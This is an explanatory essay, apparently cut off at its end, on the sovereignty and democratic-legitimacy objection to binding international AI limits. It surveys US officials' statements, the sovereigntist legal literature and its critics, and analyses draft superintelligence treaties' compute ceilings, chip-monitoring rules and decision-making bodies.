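# The sovereignty and democratic-legitimacy objection to binding international limits on AI

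## The sovereignty objection and the AI limits it is aimed at

The sovereignty objection to international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) is that a treaty or global body would take decisions about AI away from a country's voters and give them to people those voters cannot remove. American lawyers and officials made the same argument against arms control treaties and human rights covenants in the 1990s, and since 2025 the US government has made it against proposals to govern AI through the United Nations or any other international body.

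People who make the objection usually speak of sovereignty, meaning a state's independence from any higher authority. The objection's moral force comes from something narrower, popular self-rule, which is a people's power to make, and later change, the rules it lives under through officials it can remove. A dictatorship can be fully sovereign without popular self-rule.

### The new sovereigntists

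The American version of the objection got its usual name from a critic's essay in *Foreign Affairs*, *The New Sovereigntists* (Spiro 2000). The essay described a group of academics and policy analysts, many at prestigious universities, who had given an old suspicion of foreign entanglements a respectable legal form. On Spiro's account, they want the United States to deal with the world, unlike isolationists, but to join only the agreements that suit it, "international law a la carte". He saw their influence in the Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban treaty and in the Clinton administration's failure to send the Kyoto Protocol on global warming to the Senate.

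Spiro attributed three arguments to the new sovereigntists. The first concerns the content of international law, which they say is too vague for a government to know what it has agreed to and covers matters they regard as domestic, such as how a state treats its own citizens. The second concerns how international law is made. They say that officials who are not accountable to American voters write the rules, and that other countries sign them and then ignore them, so the rules constrain only law-abiding countries. The third is that America is free to opt out, because it is strong enough to stay outside, has the legal right to do so, and in some cases is required to by its Constitution.

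Spiro rejected all of this. He replied that the Constitution's own guarantees of due process and equal protection were also vague until the Supreme Court refined them, and that member states control international organisations fairly closely. He also predicted that economic pressure would make the United States comply with international rules regardless of which treaties it signed. That prediction looks weak for AI so far, because the leading companies are American and other governments want access to what they make.

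A few names recur in this literature. John Bolton, then at the American Enterprise Institute and later US ambassador to the UN and national security adviser, saw a "globalist proposal" to reduce national autonomy in almost every field of policy. Jeremy Rabkin, a political scientist then at Cornell, argued that the Constitution is secure only if sovereignty is secure. John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, warned against moving rulemaking to organisations that lack American openness and accountability. He later wrote a book with Julian Ku, a law professor at Hofstra, on fitting international cooperation to the Constitution. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, law professors at Virginia and Chicago when Spiro wrote, argued in a 1997 article that federal courts have no place enforcing international norms. Spiro called that article the opening salvo.

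John Fonte of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, brought the case to a wider public in his book *Sovereignty or Submission*. The foreign policy scholar Stewart Patrick explains in *U.S. Sovereignty at Bay?* that Fonte distinguishes rules that sovereign states negotiate with one another from arrangements that move authority to a body above them. Someone who accepts this distinction can oppose a global AI regulator and still accept a treaty on AI. Patrick found the book overheated. He thinks that voluntarily delegating limited authority, for instance to curb the spread of weapons of mass destruction, can protect American democracy.

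### The objection becomes US policy on AI

For several years the US government did not apply this argument to AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, by Laura Caroli and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the government's record on international AI governance. The first Trump administration endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The Biden administration joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and in 2024 it led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and backed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Early in 2025 the second Trump administration declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, but it did not reject global governance outright.

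On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejects all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI, according to the United Nations transcript. The US government repeated this to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and described it as the President's "clearly stated policy".

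When Kratsios objected, the UN was launching an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and setting up a scientific panel, neither of which can make a binding rule. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported the UN envoy Amandeep Gill's reply that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions" and that the new UN mechanisms offer platforms for cooperation. The objection is hard to sustain against those two bodies, except as a worry about where they might lead.

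By September 2026 the sovereignty objection had a more substantial target. Leaders of more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Neither the United States nor China signed. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

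In the same speech, Trump announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". This can mislead readers of proposals for AI limits. In the older use, superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and a ban on it would not affect most of today's systems. When Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September that the US rejects a scheme of control for "superintelligence", he meant AI in general.

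The administration refuses to give an international body authority over AI, but it is willing to talk with other countries and may accept some coordination. In that second speech, Kratsios supported international dialogue as long as it did not "drift towards global governance", Anews reported. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the White House was highly sceptical of supranational bodies. He also saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, deepfakes and threats to physical infrastructure, though the administration had not decided what to do, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. Gulf News reported that Washington and Beijing were discussing a communication channel for AI concerns at the time Trump spoke.

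The wider doctrine behind that line is in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), released on 4 December 2025 (Gotkowska and Kohut, 2025, *The new US National Security Strategy*). In it, the administration opposes the "sovereignty-sapping incursions of the most intrusive transnational organizations" and accuses earlier elites of tying the country to institutions that want to dissolve state sovereignty. It proposes to reform such institutions so that they support national sovereignty and further American interests, but does not promise to leave them all. These passages are general and do not mention AI. AI does appear among the country's core interests, where the administration says it wants American technology and standards to "drive the world forward".

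Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noticed that the administration uses sovereignty in the Strategy to resist international organisations and rights regimes, but not to limit military intervention. They cite Venezuela as an example. This is a fair criticism of the administration's consistency, but the objection could be sound even if the people who make it apply it selectively.

### Self-rule, innovation and the race with China

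American officials rarely make the democratic argument by itself. Kratsios made the clearest official statement of it so far on 23 September 2026, as quoted by MeriTalk: "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf." He told the other governments to do the same for their own people. This objection is about who decides, so if it is sound, it applies even to a wise global rule. The lawyers David Rivkin and Lee Casey expressed the underlying idea in The National Interest in 2000, when they called sovereignty the "necessary predicate of self-government".

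Kratsios (2026) raised a version of the sovereignty objection in New Delhi in February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he said that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people and "so it must be local", and he warned against international efforts that sacrifice national self-determination.

Most of the text around these lines makes a different argument, about innovation. In the Security Council statement of September 2025, only part of one sentence is about the sovereignty of nations. Far more of the statement is about the benefits of spreading AI, the harm that over-regulation does to innovation, and "so-called existential risk", which Kratsios listed among the ideological fixations that stand in the way of progress. In New Delhi he added that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries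 out. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports Trump saying that he would not "stifle growth" of something he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

These may be good reasons not to limit AI, but they count as much against an act of Congress as against a treaty, so they cannot show that a treaty is undemocratic. If voters wanted slower AI development, acting on the innovation argument would mean overruling them.

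Trump has also described AI as a contest with China, telling the General Assembly that the United States leads "by a lot" and that whoever wins in AI wins altogether. Caroli and Mande attribute the administration's rejection of global AI governance to its focus on innovation, spreading American values and competing with China, and to its doubts about large-scale risk. They don't mention self-government, but they wrote in 2025, before Kratsios made his plainest statement of that argument.

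The China argument is strongest against a limit that America adopts alone. An agreement that bound China to the same ceiling, with inspection good enough to catch cheating, would answer much of it but would not address the democratic argument. The two arguments overlap in one respect, because American officials also fear that China or its companies will shape the rules that international bodies write, and that fear is partly about who controls those bodies.

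The word "sovereignty" is ambiguous here. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that real AI sovereignty means owning and using the best available technology, and he offered American chips, models and financing to countries that want it. Sovereignty in this sense concerns infrastructure and supply, and a country could buy all of it without its voters gaining any say over AI. Appealing to sovereignty also does not necessarily mean opposing a UN role. In the September 2025 debate, Russia's representative called for respect for state sovereignty while supporting a coordinating role for the UN in AI.

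### What an international limit could be

How the objection applies depends on the legal instrument. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. Non-binding commitments, such as the Paris declaration that the United States declined to sign, are political promises between governments and create no such obligations.

"Treaty" has two meanings, and arguments about consent go wrong when people confuse them. In international law, it means any binding agreement between states, whatever its title. In American constitutional law, it means only an Article II treaty, which the president may ratify only after two thirds of the senators present consent. An executive agreement also binds the United States under international law, but the president concludes it without that Senate vote, sometimes with authority from Congress and sometimes without it.

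Most proposals for limits concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because that frontier moves, drafters look for something they can count, usually compute, the amount of calculation that chips do to train or run a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days of continuous use.

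Three kinds of limit are at issue:

- In a treaty prohibition, states promise not to build a certain kind of AI, for instance superintelligence in the older sense, and not to let anyone under their jurisdiction build it.
- An international agency is a standing body with powers that its member states give it, which might include inspecting data centres, licensing large training runs or writing technical rules.
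- A compute limit is a legal ceiling on the number of FLOP that a developer may use to train a model.

One agreement could contain all three, but they raise different difficulties for self-rule, because a legislature can read a fixed prohibition before it consents, whereas an agency will go on making decisions after the vote. A compute limit can raise either difficulty, depending on whether the agreement fixes the number or lets an agency change it.

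Testing the objection therefore starts with breaking it into claims that evidence could support or refute, then reading the proposal to see what it binds and who decides. The next step is to examine the national constitution, which governs how the country consents and which rights the agreement must respect. The procedure for changing the limits, control of the body, and the terms on which a country can leave follow. These steps are needed before comparing self-rule under the agreement with self-rule without it, when foreign governments and private companies would still make decisions about AI that affect American voters. The last step is to check what citizens want, because the objection is made in their name.

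## Breaking the objection into claims that can be checked

In its simplest form the sovereignty objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A people rules itself only if officials it can remove make the binding rules it lives under.
2. A country's voters cannot remove the people who run an international body.
3. So when an international body makes binding rules for a country, the people of that country rule themselves less than before.

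The conclusion follows, but it covers only rules that an international body makes, and people apply it more broadly than that. If a treaty itself capped every training run at 10^26 FLOP, the American officials responsible for that number would be the president who ratified the treaty and the senators who voted for it, all of whom American voters can remove. The argument above gives no reason to reject such a treaty, though it does apply to an agency that could later lower the cap to 10^25 FLOP.

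The conclusion is also only comparative. A people that rules itself less than before may still rule itself a good deal, and may have gained something worth having in return. Some sovereigntists accept this. The Yale law professor Jed Rubenfeld, who defends the objection in *Unilateralism and Constitutionalism* (2004), writes that democracy is not the only value and that international law could deserve support even if it is undemocratic, but he asks its supporters to be candid about the loss to democracy. Rabkin (2005), in *Law without nations?*, likewise wants Americans to weigh the value of agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol against the threat they pose.

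Most people already make this trade in practice. Rubenfeld observed that American conservatives rejected the International Criminal Court but welcomed the North American Free Trade Agreement, whose tribunals could rule against American environmental and worker protection laws. Amnesty International complained that global economic bodies left poor countries little power over their own affairs, but it campaigned for a strong international criminal court. If the argument is sound, an AI agency would mean some loss of democratic control, and someone would still have to judge whether the benefit justifies that loss.

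People who make the objection usually mean more than those three lines. The objection includes at least five separate claims, and each can be true of one AI proposal and false of another.

| Claim | True of an AI limit if |
|---|---|
| No real consent at home | the limit takes effect without a vote of the legislature, or legislators vote without knowing what they are accepting |
| Outsiders make the later rules | a body can tighten or reinterpret the limit after the country joins, without asking it again |
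| Nobody answers to the voters | the voters' own government cannot dismiss, overrule or defund the people who decide |
| Undemocratic states have a vote | governments that nobody elected can help to impose a rule on the country |
| Later majorities cannot undo it | a new legislature or president cannot repeal or leave the limit at a tolerable cost |

Only the claim about later majorities would count against a ratified treaty that set a fixed ceiling, created no agency and did not allow withdrawal. The claims about outsiders and accountability would count against a treaty whose agency could change the ceiling by majority vote, but if members could leave on three months' notice, a later majority could still withdraw its country.

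The claim about undemocratic states needs particular care with AI, because a limit that left out China would achieve much less. An undemocratic government can take part in an agreement by negotiating its terms or by voting on later rules made under it. The Soviet Union had to agree to every word of its arms control treaties with the United States, but it could not impose a rule on Americans, because nothing bound them until their own government consented. If China had a seat on a board that set the next year's compute ceiling by majority vote, it could help impose a ceiling on Americans that their government had voted against.

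### Which law each author has in mind

Sovereigntist writers emphasise different claims largely because they write about different kinds of law. Customary international law has no text for anyone to sign. It consists of general and consistent practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. McGinnis and Somin mainly criticise this kind of law in *Should International Law Be Part of Our Law?* (*Stanford Law Review*, 2007).

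John McGinnis and Ilya Somin, law professors at Northwestern and George Mason, use the term "raw" international law for norms that no American political institution has adopted. They object to judges using such norms to interpret the Constitution or statutes, or to constrain federal and state governments directly. They argue that many of the states whose conduct shaped modern international law were far from democratic, and that several of the most influential were totalitarian. They add that citizens know even less about how this law is made than they know about Congress.

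They value democracy as the political process most likely to produce good rules, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants undemocratic norms to displace domestic law. Evidence that some expert body writes better AI rules than Congress does would weaken this argument, because it depends on the quality of the rules, but would not weaken Kratsios's version of the objection, which is about who decides.

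McGinnis and Somin do not extend their argument to treaties that the United States has ratified, because consent by the Senate, or a statute passed by Congress, "obviates the democracy deficit". In a later blog post, *Is Resistance to International Law Futile?*, Somin wrote that international law adopted through the domestic process is probably no worse, on average, than other domestic legislation.

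The usual error is to use an argument about customary law against a ratified treaty. Someone quotes the line that international law has a democracy deficit to object to a proposed AI treaty, even though the treaty would not bind the United States until the Senate had voted. McGinnis and Somin's argument does not support that objection. It would become relevant if the United States stayed outside an AI treaty and a court later treated the treaty's limit as customary law. That worry has some basis, since Rubenfeld cites international lawyers who hold that a widely accepted norm can bind even states that never agreed to it.

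Fonte objects instead to bodies with authority over their member states. The conservative editor John O'Sullivan, in a sympathetic review of *Sovereignty or Submission*, uses Hungary to show where Fonte draws the line. When Hungary joined NATO, it promised to aid any member under attack, which is about as serious a promise as a state can make. But the Hungarians knew what they were promising, so O'Sullivan counts it as an exercise of sovereignty. When Hungary joined the European Union, it agreed to apply future laws even if it had voted against them, which he counts as a partial loss of sovereignty.

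O'Sullivan adds that voters cannot amend an international law or vote the European Commission out of office. He slightly overstates the European case, because the elected European Parliament can dismiss the Commission, though the voters of any one country cannot. Some of his other examples are weaker. In 1997 a UN committee that monitors a treaty on women's rights complained that only 30 per cent of Slovenia's children were in day care. In 2001, he writes, another committee told the United States to give up First Amendment protection for what it regarded as hate speech. These committees can stretch the meaning of a treaty and embarrass a government, but they cannot change its law, and the First Amendment stayed as it was. An AI agency with the same powers would be irritating at worst. The European Union supports his objection better, because member states must obey its laws.

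Rabkin's objection is close to Fonte's but starts from constitutional theory. According to a review for the Independent Institute, he draws on John Locke's view that law gets its authority from a legislature, and he complains that for advocates of global governance "legislative consent to law is not so important to the authority of law". Another reviewer of *Law Without Nations?* (2006) contrasted this with the more familiar argument for American unilateralism, that global institutions do not serve American interests. Rabkin would object to yielding sovereignty to them even if they did.

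People can raise this objection without opposing treaties in general. The National Interest's *International Law vs. the American Constitution* points out that the founding generation made treaties part of the supreme law of the land and did not see them as a threat to government by consent. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor who defends democratic sovereignty, calls for "robust multilateralism among sovereigns" in *Does Anyone Really Want a Parliament of Man?* (2009).

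Senator Mike Lee of Utah draws the line in much the same place. In *The Importance of the Legislature* (2022), he accepts the NATO treaty and the main world trade agreement as law because Americans consented to them through their elected representatives. He says the Paris climate agreement, which President Obama joined without a Senate vote, has no legal force for Americans. But he also opposes ratifying the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, mainly because of the International Seabed Authority, a body in Jamaica that controls deep-sea mining and distributes royalties among states. Lee therefore thinks a treaty needs a Senate vote to be legitimate, but he would still vote against one that sets up this kind of body. He would see an agency that licensed large training runs as much more like the Seabed Authority than like NATO.

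### The case against ratified treaties

Rubenfeld goes further than McGinnis and Somin, because he thinks that even a ratified treaty can be undemocratic. He starts from the ordinary rule that one legislature can repeal what an earlier one enacted. Constitutions are an exception, and democracies usually require extra popular participation before adopting one. Treaties can also be meant to bind later legislatures, but they require less participation than an ordinary law. Negotiators often draft them in secret and present them to legislators to accept or reject as a whole. In the United States, an Article II treaty does not need a vote in the House of Representatives, which represents the population more closely than the Senate does.

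The European Union is his main evidence that ratification does not guarantee democratic legitimacy. Elected governments agreed to every treaty that created it, yet both its supporters and its critics speak of its democratic deficit. He argues that this complaint would make no sense if consent at the start were enough.

This is a strong reply to people who defend a powerful AI agency only by noting that the Senate would have to approve it, since the Senate would not be approving the agency's later decisions. It is weaker when the limit is a fixed ceiling. The complaint that later majorities cannot undo a treaty has less force in the United States than elsewhere, as Rubenfeld concedes, because a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in American courts. The country could still be in breach of its obligations to other states.

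Rubenfeld explains which treaties he would accept by comparing them to dealings with a car dealer. Someone who agrees to pay for a car in instalments gives up very little power over his own life and uses the contract to get what he wants. Someone who marries the dealer ties most of his important decisions to another person's wishes. If the couple then hand all their disputes to a special family court that nobody else can overrule, they change their ability to govern themselves even more, although they agreed to every step.

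Rubenfeld, one of the most demanding sovereigntist writers, therefore argues that the United States should be much more willing to sign treaties that are narrow in scope and create no supranational body to supervise its policies or to make, interpret or apply its law. He thinks such treaties are useful for prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both defect than when neither does. Many advocates of AI limits describe the race between developers in these terms. If they are right, Rubenfeld's argument supports a compute ceiling agreed between states, but it also gives a reason not to let an agency set that ceiling.

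John Bolton applies the objection most broadly. *Should We Take Global Governance Seriously?* (2000) lists threatened fields ranging from labour and health to political and military affairs, and in it he mocks "Globalists" who each clutch a favourite new treaty. He complains that they harm popular sovereignty and constitutionalism, and also that they restrict American power and flexibility in foreign policy. The second complaint is about what the United States can do abroad, and a dictator could make it too. Yet in a 2016 column quoted by the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, Bolton wrote that international organisations take many forms and that treating them as interchangeable serves no purpose.

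Julian Ku and John Yoo want to limit international law's effect at home more than they want to reject it. A Federalist Society review of their book, *Taming Globalization*, describes the worry behind this position, that the more law negotiators make abroad, the less Americans make under their own constitutional system. In a summary published by Law & Liberty, they propose that judges should presume treaties to be non-self-executing, meaning that a treaty is not enforceable as domestic law until Congress passes an act to carry it out. They also want the president to have the main authority to interpret international law and to end the country's international obligations.

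If courts followed the first proposal, an AI treaty would normally need a vote in both houses before it could change the law for American companies. That would answer much of Rubenfeld's complaint about the House. The proposal about the president is harder to defend as a gain for self-rule. Voters can remove a president, but they also elect Congress. McGinnis and Somin see no reason to let a president set aside a treaty the Senate has ratified, or to give his interpretation much deference.

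### Doubts about cheating

Sovereigntists who have written about new technology often make a different, practical argument. McGinnis argued against a ban on AI research in *Accelerating AI* (2010), and Rabkin and Yoo opposed new restrictions on robotic, cyber and space weapons in *Striking Power* (2017). Much of their case is that governments could not reliably detect violations, so a ban would hold back the countries that obeyed it and help the ones that cheated. McGinnis was writing before frontier AI work required enormous data centres, which inspectors are more likely to find than a few researchers with ordinary computers. Inspectors would still have to establish what the chips were computing.

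Lee mixes this practical doubt with his democratic argument. He says that China signed the Paris agreement and went on emitting as before, without consequences. He also points out that China skipped the hearing on its South China Sea claims and carried on as before when an international tribunal ruled against it in 2016. These are reasons to doubt that China would keep to a compute ceiling, but they have no bearing on whether American voters would have consented to one. Even perfect inspection would leave that question open.

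The distinction matters for design because the obvious answer to one objection can make the other worse. Good inspection seems to need a standing body with the right to enter data centres, which is the kind of body sovereigntists distrust. Yoo raised this problem in 1998 about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own international inspectorate. In a passage Lee quotes, Yoo warned that Congress cannot control people who are "not responsible to Congress, the President, or any other federal authority".

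Governments could partly avoid this problem by inspecting each other. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, officials of the two governments inspected each other's sites, and the treaty gave no outside body power over either country. An AI agreement like this would come closer to satisfying Rubenfeld than one with an international inspectorate. Mutual inspection would be harder to organise among dozens of countries, though, because most of them could not supply expert inspectors.

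### Courts, central banks and the power to take power back

The premise that removable officials must make all binding rules is too strict as it stands, because no democracy meets it. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik made this point in *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (2002), an article about the European Union. National democracies also deliberately insulate courts and central banks from voters. For example, the unelected Federal Reserve sets interest rates for Americans. If that is compatible with self-rule, an AI agency's board cannot be illegitimate merely because nobody elected it.

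Sovereigntists reply that a legislature can take those powers back. Congress created the Federal Reserve by statute and could abolish it the same way, but no national legislature can do that to an international body.

Courts are a harder case because Congress cannot repeal a Supreme Court ruling on the Constitution. Rubenfeld answers that American judges are tied to democratic politics in other ways. Politicians choose them, they share the country's political culture, and the people can amend the Constitution. Presidents and Congress also fight the Court from time to time. Franklin Roosevelt failed in his attempt to add justices who would support the New Deal, but on Rubenfeld's account the Court eventually gave way. Rubenfeld wants judges to answer to the nation's self-government over time, but not to follow public opinion from day to day, which would end their independence. He thinks an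 international tribunal answers to no nation in this way.

The reply is a good one, but it requires changing the first premise to say that a people rules itself only if officials it can remove either make the binding rules or can take back the power to make them. The objector then has to show both that voters cannot remove an agency's board and that the country's own president and Congress could not recover the power they had given away.

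Recovering power from an international body usually means leaving the agreement or refusing to carry out a decision. This is harder than amending a statute, because one member cannot rewrite the rules alone, and a country that leaves loses the promises other members made in return. But domestic powers can be hard to recover too. A constitutional amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. A treaty that allows a country to leave after six months is much easier to undo. And if Ku and Yoo are right that the president can end international obligations, a single elected official could withdraw the country, so their own doctrine weakens the claim that treaties bind later majorities.

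### Critics who reject the premise

In *The new sovereigntist challenge for global governance*, Goodhart and Taninchev (2011) grant that the new sovereigntists have identified a serious tension between global governance and popular sovereignty, but they deny that democracy has to mean popular sovereignty. They argue that this conception of democracy depends on conditions that no longer exist, because countries now depend on one another so much that the idea of a people as the sole author of its own rules is becoming incoherent. They propose a conception of global democracy that does not copy popular sovereignty and still supports democracy within states.

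How well this argument applies to AI depends on the country. A small state without frontier developers has little control over frontier AI whatever it signs, and its voters may lose almost nothing by joining an agency. Rubenfeld himself accepts that small states may reasonably choose international governance for this sort of reason. The argument is weaker for the United States, because many of the leading companies are American and Congress can regulate them by ordinary statute. Congress cannot decide how developers in other countries behave, and that is a real limit on American self-rule. But no people has ever controlled everything that affects it, so it takes a further argument to show that the ideal of self-rule has become incoherent.

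In *On Sovereignty and Post-sovereignty* (2015), the political theorist Petra Gümplová argues for keeping sovereignty. She says critics confuse it with the absolute version that people took from Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, in which one undivided power stands above the law. The American Constitution divided and limited power from the beginning without abolishing sovereignty. On her account, sovereignty connects lawmaking to democratic politics, and if people give it up, other kinds of power will replace it, including those of capital, expertise and technology.

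Gümplová's argument also conflicts with a claim made by some sovereigntists. O'Sullivan reports with approval Fonte's claim that pooling sovereignty means losing it, because pooling creates a new authority above the participating countries. If sovereignty can be divided and limited, as Gümplová says, then a country that gives an AI agency one narrow power has not surrendered its sovereignty as a whole. How much it lost would depend on which power it handed over and on what terms.

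The Yale political philosopher Seyla Benhabib makes the boldest reply, arguing that international law can increase self-rule. In *The new sovereigntism and transnational law* (2016), she distinguishes the sovereignty of the state from the sovereignty of the people. When an international human rights court restrains a state, it can strengthen people whom that state had marginalised or excluded, and so make the people as a whole more sovereign. She expects each public to argue about such norms and adapt them to its own institutions, a process she calls "democratic iterations". One of her main examples is *Hirst v the United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners.

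This argument is strongest for a right to vote, since a wider franchise gives more people a say in the rules. Even Rubenfeld accepts that some minimal rights of voting and speech are preconditions of democracy. Beyond those, he advises extreme scepticism, because people tend to describe whatever they value most as something democracy requires, such as property on the right and human rights on the left.

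Most AI limits are unlike the *Hirst* case. A compute ceiling gives nobody a vote, and it restrains companies and laboratories more than it protects an excluded group. An advocate could still argue that superintelligence, in the older sense, would end self-rule, and that a ceiling is therefore a precondition of democracy. The advocate would need evidence that the danger is real and that the ceiling would reduce it, because Benhabib's argument about rights does not supply either.

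## Reading a proposal: what it binds and who decides

People often argue about international AI limits without a text in front of them. With a text, a reader can find out how much of the sovereignty objection applies by asking six questions:

- Is it binding? Terms such as "party", "entry into force" and "withdrawal" usually mark a binding agreement, whatever its title. Governments that are only making a political promise tend to write that they "intend" to act or "call on" others to act.
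- Whom does it bind? International agreements normally bind states, which then have to pass laws or regulations to control companies.
- What does it forbid? Legislators can read a number before they vote. If the text forbids "dangerous AI", somebody will have to decide later what that means.
- Who decides? This includes decisions about permissions and exceptions as well as new rules.
- Who inspects? The inspectors might work for the country's own government, for a rival government or for an international agency.
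- Who enforces? The possibilities run from domestic courts to sanctions and military force.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The fullest draft so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues present the draft as an illustration, call its numbers guesses, and concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

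The agreement is clearly meant to be binding, since it has parties, unlimited duration and a procedure for leaving. However, none of its fifteen articles covers how a country joins or what brings the agreement into force, so an American reader cannot tell whether the Senate or Congress as a whole would vote on it.

The obligations fall on states, and each state would have to impose them on the companies, universities and researchers in its territory. The draft would also affect countries that don't join. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, and could take action against a non-member that tried to build superintelligence. Voters in non-member countries would feel the effects of rules that none of their officials had accepted.

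#### What the draft forbids

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, but the definition hardly matters in practice, because members would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The limits themselves are numbers:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | no approval needed |
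| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Further training of a model that already exists when the agreement starts | banned above 10^23 FLOP |

A technical body could grant exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

The limit is low even by the standards of 2025. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B, a model anyone can download, with about 5 × 10^24. Those figures are about four and five times the limit, and neither model is close to the frontier in late 2026. Between 50 and 100 models were already over the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

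This matters for consent because a voter who heard only that the agreement bans superintelligence would probably not expect it to ban new models on the scale of ones that are already free to download. The drafters set the limit so low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they would rather stop too early than too late. Even so, senators should be told what the limit is as well as what it is for.

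The draft would also require any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, but some would have to move them to another building.

The drafters chose 16 to fit the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit number format that some developers use for training. If a developer gets half of that in practice, 16 chips perform

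16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that speed it takes about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1 would take about eight years. So the chips that members leave unmonitored are of little use for prohibited training. But ten thousand chips in a large data centre, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, which is why the drafters want to monitor large sites continuously and not just visit them once a year.

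The remaining prohibition covers research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on methods for spreading training across many small sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Members could still research particular applications, such as drug discovery. The technical body would decide which restricted research governments must monitor and which they must ban, so legislators could not know the exact boundary before they voted. Restricting research and inspecting private premises also raise questions about constitutional rights, which need separate treatment.

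Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but cannot make the compute limit work without it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what had previously taken 2.7 × 10^25. To keep capability where it was, governments would have to lower the ceiling from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

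This is a problem for anyone who hopes to satisfy sovereigntists with a fixed ceiling and no agency, the kind of narrow treaty that Rubenfeld's argument supports. That ceiling would limit capability less each year. Governments could accept that, renegotiate the number periodically, restrict research, or let a body change the number. The draft does the last two.

#### Who decides

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Both would have to agree on the budget, general policy and the Director-General who runs the technical body, and each could veto that body's decisions. The Council could admit other members later.

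Because of the veto, this is much less like the European Union than it may sound. China could not use the Council to impose a new restriction on Americans that the US government opposed. (Temporary emergency changes are an exception, and belong with the rules on who can change the limits.)

But a veto protects a country only against new rules, so it doesn't help when the agreement already bans something unless somebody permits it. For example, a software company in Texas that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Either could refuse or demand changes, and the American government would have no way under the agreement to overrule the Chinese inspector.

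Chip factories would face the same difficulty, because any sale or transfer of the machines that make AI chips, even within one member country, would need the Council's consensus. China could therefore stop a manufacturer from delivering a machine to a factory in Arizona.

The United States would have the same power over Chinese projects, and Americans who worry about losing the race might think the exchange worthwhile. It would still be a loss of self-rule in the sovereigntist sense. Every week, officials of a government that no American elected would approve American projects one at a time, which Cold War arms control never let Moscow do.

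The objection is even stronger for other countries. India or France could join, but would have no vote on the Council unless the two founders admitted them to it. The founders could also invite a country to take part in a debate. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies and keeps decisions quick. That may be true, but it will not persuade an Indian voter that she has a say in the rules.

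Another version of the draft has the same training limits and 16-chip rule but different rules for making decisions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference in which every member has one vote and a council of 15 governments. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have council seats without vetoes, and the conference would elect the other ten. The council would make most decisions by simple majority.

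Under that version, other governments could outvote the United States, and the claim that undemocratic states have a vote would apply in full. But no Chinese inspector would have to approve the Texas company's model. The company would send its plans to the agency and could begin training if the agency did not answer or ask for more time within 30 days. People who object only to "a treaty on superintelligence" have not said whether they mind being outvoted or mind a rival government's officials ruling on particular American projects. Americans with the first concern should prefer the first version, while those with the second concern might prefer this one.

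#### Who inspects and who enforces

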